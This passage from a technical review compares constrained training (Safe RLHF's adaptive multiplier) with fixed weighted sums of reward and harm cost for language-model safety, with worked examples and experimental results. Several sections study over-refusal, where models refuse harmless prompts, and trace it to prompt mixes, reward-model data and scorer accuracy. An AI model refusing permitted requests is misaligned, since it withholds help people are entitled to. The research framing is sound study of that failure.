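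On harmful prompts, reasoning tokens receive a reward for harmfulness, and final-answer tokens receive a reward for safety. The harmfulness reward is capped at 0.3 so that the reasoning doesn't become as harmful as possible. GRPO computes a separate advantage for each part. On harmless prompts, the whole response receives a reward for helpfulness, which keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

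The two rewards had to be kept separate. When Kim and Kumar applied their sum to every token, harmful reasoning kept increasing and spread to harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful. When they then left out responses whose final answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers occurred together in the original model.

SEAR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was tested on resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts from XSTest, FalseReject and Fortress. Its combined score was 0.930. The same setup with a reward for safe answers alone scored 0.892, and adding the harmful-reasoning reward without separating it scored 0.910. TARS, a seven-billion-parameter model from earlier work, scored 0.909.

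The combined score is a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the squares), an odd choice for measuring a trade-off because it favours lopsided results. A model that scores 0.90 on both safety and compliance gets 0.900, while one that scores 1.00 and 0.80 gets 0.906. The F1 score that Mu and colleagues used penalises lopsided results instead. We therefore can't tell from an improvement of 0.038 how many needless refusals the method removed. The method also deliberately fills the model's reasoning with harmful material, which a developer would have to keep from users.

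### Constraint, cost model or prompt mix?

The clearest case of over-refusal with a known cause involved no constraint. In an early run with human safety data, the OpenAI model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set and got a perfect score for safety. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons used to train the reward model. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their low-ranked answers, so the data contained three times as many good examples of refusing as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as useful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training set.

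The researchers fixed the data by adding a low-ranked refusal to every harmless prompt, and the next model answered 84.7% of harmless requests in the human evaluation. They later varied the ratio of prompts that should be refused to prompts that should be answered, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The mix of training examples can therefore cause over-refusal by itself, under ordinary PPO.

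A more accurate scorer can also reduce needless refusals. When Mu and colleagues used larger models to grade responses against the rules, these refusals fell while safety stayed about the same. The largest grader was right about 94% of the time and the smallest about 44%. A cost model that can't distinguish dangerous answers from harmless ones on dangerous-sounding topics should also cause needless refusals, though Pandit and colleagues' XSTest results suggest that the effect on Safe RLHF was small.

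The argument that the constraint itself makes models refuse harmless requests is mostly theoretical. When λ is shared, dangerous prompts can raise the penalty applied to harmless ones, and a budget that is too strict can keep that penalty high. But when Han added the corrected budgets and kept the main reward and optimizer the same, refusals of harmless requests rose by less than three percentage points. Those runs used separate multipliers for harmful and harmless prompts, so they don't test the single λ used in Safe RLHF.

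If the Beaver models were over-cautious, their training prompts are a more likely cause than the multiplier. In the first round, about two thirds of the prompts were safety questions that the model could not yet handle. The later rounds had fewer of those but added attacks written by the research team. A model trained on that mix gets much more practice recognizing danger than recognizing harmless questions that only sound dangerous.

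## Does a constraint beat a weighted sum of reward and cost?

A developer could drop the cost budget and train on reward minus a fixed weight times cost. The case for keeping the budget rests on three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that a constraint produces better models than any fixed weight can, that it finds a good model in fewer training runs, and that it represents the safety requirement more accurately. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes all three claims about deep learning in general and cites Safe RLHF as an example of constrained training at scale. It limits the argument to non-negotiable requirements.

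### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Their example asks for a number $x$ that solves

$$\min_{0\le x\le\pi/2}\ \cos x\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sin x\le\epsilon$$

Suppose $\cos x$ measures lost helpfulness and $\sin x$ measures harm. As $x$ grows, lost helpfulness falls and harm rises, so the best choice is the largest $x$ that keeps harm within the limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best choice is $x\approx0.52$, where lost helpfulness is about 0.87.

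The weighted-sum method would instead minimize $\cos x+c\sin x$ for some fixed weight $c$. The table shows this sum at the correct solution and at the two ends of the range.

| x | cos x | sin x | Total, c = 0.58 | Total, c = 1 | Total, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.52 (correct) | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.87 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 2 |

For any weight below 1, the lowest total is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For any weight above 1, the lowest total is at 0, which does no harm but gives up more helpfulness than the limit requires. The problem's true Lagrange multiplier is 0.58, but at that weight the correct solution has the highest total in the range.

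This happens because the sine and cosine, plotted against each other, trace a quarter circle that bulges away from the point of zero harm and zero loss. Minimizing a weighted sum is equivalent to sliding a straight line outwards from that point until it touches the curve, and the line always touches an end of this curve first. Ramirez and colleagues point out that developers can't easily check whether their own trade-off curve bulges this way, because they would have to know the curve near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem.

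### What changes when the model can randomize

The example requires a single value of $x$. If we instead choose at random, picking 0 half the time and π/2 the other half, the average sine is 0.5, which meets the limit on average. The average cosine is also 0.5, much better than 0.87. Mixing replaces the bulge with a straight line between the two ends, and at a weight of 1 every point on that line has the same weighted sum. Minimizing the weighted sum can therefore give the best mixture, but it can also give any other mixture of the two ends.

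A language model already randomizes, because it assigns a probability to every answer. Suppose we use the best policy for a budget of 0 for half of all answers and the best policy for a budget of 2 for the other half. The average cost is then at most 1, the reward is midway between the two policies' rewards, and the KL penalty is at most the average of their penalties. The best policy for a budget of 1 must therefore do at least as well as the average of the two. The same holds for any two budgets, so a graph of the best attainable result against the budget never falls below a straight line between two of its points.

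So at each budget, some straight line touches this graph from above, and its slope is the correct multiplier, $\lambda^*$. No policy lies above the line, so the best policy within the budget also maximizes reward minus $\lambda^*$ times cost, after subtracting the KL penalty. No other policy can tie with it, because a blend of two different policies has a KL penalty below their average and would therefore score higher than either. This is why a fixed weight of 0.37 gave the same mixture as a budget of zero in the door-lock example. Huang and colleagues state the result formally for language models, on the condition that some policy meets the constraint with some margin.

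This is more complicated for a language model because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose one model always answers "yes, sure" and another always answers "no, sorry". Mixing their answers gives each reply half the time, but averaging their next-token probabilities could also produce "yes, sorry". In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) dealt with this problem for reinforcement learning in general. They used the fact that for any two policies, some third policy visits each state and takes each action exactly as often as a mixture of the two would. Weights and limits therefore trace the same Pareto front, the set of policies whose reward can't rise without a higher cost. They still prefer limits, because it is hard to predict which point on the front a given weight will lead to.

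### What a real network can reach

These arguments allow every possible policy, while a network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some of them. The blend of two policies it can represent may be one that it can't. Suppose a small network could learn only these three policies:

| Policy | Reward after the KL charge | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 1.6 | 2 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0 |
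| Cautious | 0.2 | −2 |

With a budget of zero, the middle policy is the best choice, but no weight gives it the highest total. The eager policy has the highest total at weights below 0.35, and the cautious policy does at weights above 0.35.

An adaptive multiplier would have this problem too. If training finds the best policy for each value of λ, the policy will jump between eager and cautious as λ crosses 0.35, without ever settling in between. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their own example, where ordinary Lagrangian updates don't converge. They recovered the correct solution by adding a term that responds to the current violation, as in the PID controllers described earlier. Safe RLHF's update has no such term, so even if a language model's trade-off curve has hollows, the published algorithm isn't well suited to finding the solutions inside them.

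How much could a network lose this way? Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the network can closely imitate any policy. If its action probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon$ in total in every state, the resulting distribution over states and actions is off by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. For a language model without discounting, the length of the answer takes the place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With an error of 0.01 per token and an answer of 500 tokens, the bound is 5. Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure, so the bound tells us nothing. To bring it down to 0.1, the error per token would have to be at most 0.0002.

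*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) gives a bound, meant for language models, on the difference between the ideal constrained policy and what Lagrangian training of a network can achieve. The bound depends on a "parametrization gap", which measures how far the network falls short of representing the ideal policies. The size of this gap is assumed, so the theorem doesn't establish how much a particular model loses. The method it supports alternates between training the model for the current λ and adjusting λ, so it is a guided search over fixed weights on cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* leaves extending its guarantees to real networks as future work, because the problem may no longer be convex.

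Some indirect evidence suggests that the hollows are small in practice. When Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with eight precomputed weights, the results came close to all eight safety targets. A large hollow in that range should have put some of the targets out of reach.

One half of the equivalence needs no assumption about the network. If a model has the highest attainable total for some fixed weight, no other attainable model can have a higher reward (after the KL penalty) at the same or lower cost, because that model's total would be higher. A constraint may reach solutions that no fixed weight would produce, but it can't produce a model that beats a fully optimized weighted-sum model on both reward and cost.

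### Safe RLHF against seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues appear to have found such a model. They trained on $R-\nu C$ with weights $\nu$ of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues report smaller improvements than with Safe RLHF.

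If all these runs had reached the best policy for the same scores and the same KL penalty, Safe RLHF could not have beaten the fixed-weight runs on both. GPT-4 may have judged qualities that the reward and cost models don't measure. Or the fixed-weight runs may have stopped short of their optimum, in which case the adaptive multiplier may have helped as a training schedule. Starting with a strong penalty and relaxing it later could make learning easier, even if the final weight is no better than other fixed weights.

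The two methods may also have had KL penalties of different relative strength. Safe RLHF divides its combined score by $1+\lambda$, but the formula for the fixed-weight runs does not include this division. If Dai and colleagues used that formula as printed, with the same KL weight, the run with a cost weight of 2 had only a third of the relative KL penalty that Safe RLHF would have at λ = 2. At a cost weight of 100, the penalty would have been negligible compared with the scores. It is also unclear whether both methods used the same cost model. Dai and colleagues write that Safe RLHF reduces to the fixed-weight method if the multiplier stops updating and the cost model can no longer classify answers as safe or unsafe, which suggests that the cost model in the fixed-weight runs may have learned from rankings alone.

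The choice of weights also matters. No baseline used a weight between 0.01 and 0.5, a fiftyfold gap in which Safe RLHF's λ may have stayed for most of training. By the earlier estimate, λ could have fallen from 1 to about 0.14 during the first round, passing 0.5 within 20 updates. In the door-lock example, the same seven weights would also miss the budget of zero, because a weight of 0.01 leaves the average cost at 1.71 and the next weight, 0.5, lowers it to −0.58.

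Dai and colleagues also had to choose settings for Safe RLHF by hand, including the budget, the starting value of λ and its learning rate. The first round's budget of zero had a natural meaning, because the safety labels define that boundary. But the starting value of 1 was also one of the two fixed weights that gave the best balance in the comparison, so the adaptive run began with a good guess. They don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs, and they compare a single Safe RLHF setting with seven fixed weights. Testing several budgets would have produced a second trade-off curve to compare with the one from the fixed weights.

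In this experiment, Safe RLHF did better than all seven fixed weights tested, but a different fixed weight might have matched it. In the robot tests by Spoor and colleagues, who chose each fixed weight from a sweep of 25 values, neither the constraint nor the fixed weight was consistently better.

### Han's fixed-weight runs

For a closer comparison, Han took the fixed weights from a run with a 10% harm budget, in which the harm multiplier peaked at 2.0 and ended at 1.42. Han then trained one model with the multiplier fixed at 2.0 and another with it fixed at 1.42.

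In Han's setup, the main reward on a harmful prompt already falls by one point for each point of harm, so the total weight on harm is 1 + λ.

| Run | Average λ | Total weight on harm | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 0 | 1 | 12.2% |
| Fixed at 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.42 | 12.0% |
| 10% budget | 1.60 | 2.60 | 7.6% |
| Fixed at 2 | 2 | 3 | 8.1% |

The model with a fixed weight of 2 was about as safe as the one trained with the budget. Only 47 of roughly 1,000 prompts got a harmful answer from just one of the two models, and the 26 to 21 split between them could easily be chance (p = 0.56). So a fixed weight can match a budget, as the theory predicts, but Han points out that the weight came from the budget run.

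The result at 1.42 is harder to interpret. Han takes it as evidence that the final value of λ isn't enough to find a weight that works, and that you need its path during training. Oddly, though, raising the total weight on harm from 1 to 2.42 barely changed the share of harmful answers, while raising it another 7% cut that share by more than a third. The timing may matter, since the adaptive multiplier was higher in the middle of training than at the end. Random variation is at least as plausible an explanation, because Han ran each fixed weight only once, and repeated runs with the same budget differed by nearly five percentage points.

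If λ had settled at 1.42, a long enough run with the weight fixed at that value should, in theory, end at the same policy. Eighty steps were probably too few for either run to reach that policy, so the comparison partly measures how quickly each method changes the model.

Han also tried the weight of 2 with a different scorer, the open four-billion-parameter model. Each figure in the next table comes from a single run with unscaled advantages.

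| Held-out harm | Jev scorer | Open scorer |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Fixed weight of 2 | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| 10% budget, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| 10% budget, corrected scores | 5.7% | 7.1% |

The fixed weight had nearly the same effect with both scorers, lowering harm by 4.1 percentage points with one and 3.6 with the other. Han still concludes that it doesn't carry over between scorers, because with the open scorer it did clearly worse than the corrected budget (9.7% against 7.1%). The budget with uncorrected scores carried over much worse than the fixed weight. It worked with Jev but barely reduced harm with the open scorer, whose inflated refusal scores activated a second penalty that the model didn't need.

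The corrected budget did best with both scorers, but the correction may explain more of its advantage than the adaptive multiplier does. With the open scorer, the corrected run ended with a harm multiplier of 2.09 and a refusal multiplier of zero, nearly the same as the 2 and zero used in the fixed-weight run. The clearest remaining difference is that the corrected run used more accurate probabilities in its penalty. Han didn't test a fixed weight with corrected probabilities.

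### How many training runs does each method need?

Even if both methods can reach the same model, finding it may take more training runs with a fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. They needed seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty weight (two to bracket the target and five to narrow it down). A constrained method can meet the target in one run.

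In a second test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. The researchers tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as learning rates for an adaptive multiplier, and 15 of them hit the 70% target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it.

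Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, where the jump occurs. A developer who noticed the jump could search that interval in a few more runs. Still, the test supports their main point that tuning the weight differs from tuning a learning rate, because a poor weight changes which problem training solves, not just how well training solves it.

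That distinction is less sharp when training is too short for the multiplier to settle, as in Han's run with a 5% harm budget. The multiplier's learning rate and starting value then affect the final model, much as a weight would.

Constrained training also requires tuning. Dai and colleagues changed the budget, the multiplier's starting value and its learning rate between rounds. Safe RLHF-V needed a ceiling on the multiplier, and Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to find good thresholds. Ramirez and colleagues say constrained methods aren't more widely used partly because developers have to tune damping and learning rates. The multiplier also keeps moving because each batch gives a slightly different estimate of the violation.

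A weighted sum can be used without finding the weight by trial and error. One-shot dualization calculates the weight from sampled answers before training begins, so it needs only one training run per target.

For a model the size of Alpaca-7B, avoiding a sweep saves a modest amount of time. At 10 to 20 hours per round, seven runs on one server would take 70 to 140 hours, while annotation for Safe RLHF took two weeks per round. The savings matter much more to a developer whose single run occupies thousands of processors for weeks. However, each constrained run takes somewhat more compute. In the tests by Ramirez and colleagues, the multiplier added only 5.2% and 1.6% to the training time, but Safe RLHF also trains a separate critic for cost. A weighted sum can use one critic for the combined score, which reduces the number of networks from six to five.

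### Which settings carry over to a new scorer?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that limits carry over more naturally than weights because they are in the same units as the quantity they limit. This is true of sparsity, since half of the parameters means the same thing in every network. A learned cost has no fixed unit, so whether a limit on it carries over depends on how the new cost model differs from the old one.

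| Change in the cost model | Fixed weight | Budget of 0 | Budget of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores double | Must be halved | Stays the same | Must become −6 |
| All scores rise by 5 | Stays the same | Must become 5 | Must become 2 |

A weighted sum depends only on differences in cost between answers, so a shift that adds the same amount to every cost doesn't affect it. A budget of zero still works after a change of scale because the multiplier can halve if costs double. A budget of −3, like those in Safe RLHF's later rounds, has to be reset after either a shift or a change of scale. A budget defined as an improvement over the starting model still works after a shift, but developers would have to adjust it for scale. A budget on the rate of harmful answers carries over best to a new scorer, provided developers calibrate each one.

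Budgets have a clearer advantage when the model changes and the scorer stays the same. A fixed weight keeps penalizing cost even if the new model already meets its budget, whereas the multiplier can fall to zero, as it did with the corrected budget on Han's eight-billion-parameter model.

### Can anyone check the requirement?

Third, Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable, because it is a claim about the model that others can check, report and contest, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Under a weighted sum, a developer can relax the same requirement by lowering a weight, which looks like routine tuning. Their example is a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe answers but ends up producing a few in exchange for a small gain in helpfulness.

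Safe RLHF's constraint permits the same exchange, because it limits only the average cost. Regulators and members of the public also could not meaningfully contest a limit such as "an average cost of at most −3 according to our cost model". A limit on the share of answers that people judge harmful would be much easier to check.

A developer can also weaken a constraint without changing its stated limit. Adding easy prompts to the training mix lowers the average cost, a new cost model can change the scale of the scores, and a low cap on the multiplier can leave the limit unenforced. Outsiders would need to know all these details to tell whether the requirement had stayed the same.

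A developer who trains with fixed weights can still publish a limit. For example, the developer could announce that it will release a model only if people judge at most 2% of its answers on a specified test harmful. Ramirez and colleagues accept that developers can measure the level a weighted sum reaches, but object that the training problem contains no stated level to compare it with. A release test would supply that level, and would arguably be a better safeguard than a training constraint, because a model that satisfies a constraint in training may still violate it on new prompts.

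Putting the limit into training still helps the developer notice problems. A multiplier that keeps growing is a sign that the model can't meet the limit or that the scorer is wrong. With a fixed weight, the developer would have to track the average cost during training to notice the same problem.

### When a weight is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues recommend weights for soft preferences and for quantities that have no clear threshold. Much of what people call safety in a chatbot fits that description. A developer may want fewer preachy remarks or less crude language without being able to say how much is acceptable. Any threshold the developer chose would be arbitrary, and training would no longer reward improvements beyond it. Han's 20% harm budget had this effect and left the model about as harmful as one trained without a budget.

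A fixed weight always rewards gains in helpfulness and reductions in harm at the same relative rate. This is reasonable for mild harms, where a much more useful answer may justify a little more rudeness. It is a poor way to treat instructions for building weapons, because enough extra helpfulness on harmless questions could offset the harm of providing them.

A developer can use both. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* sets out a training problem that combines several preferences with weights and treats other qualities as constraints:

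$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in\mathcal S}w_kR_k(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[R_j(x,y)]\ge b_j\ \text{ for each } j\in\mathcal H$$

Here $\mathcal S$ contains the soft preferences, such as helpfulness and brevity, and $\mathcal H$ contains the requirements, each with its own minimum score $b_j$ and its own multiplier. The weights $w_k$ add up to one and express how much the developer cares about each preference. A developer could then assign a weight to mild rudeness and set a limit on weapons instructions, though the limit would still apply only to an average.

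The methods that large developers have published tend to use weights or other balances set by hand. Anthropic's team adjusted the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data in its 2022 work. Dai and colleagues say that the approach used for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, requires developers to balance reward and cost by hand. OpenAI's rule-based rewards from 2024 are a weighted sum, though the weights are fitted. These accounts are all at least two years old and describe individual methods rather than the complete training of a current model, so we can't tell from them whether any of the three companies has since tried a cost budget.
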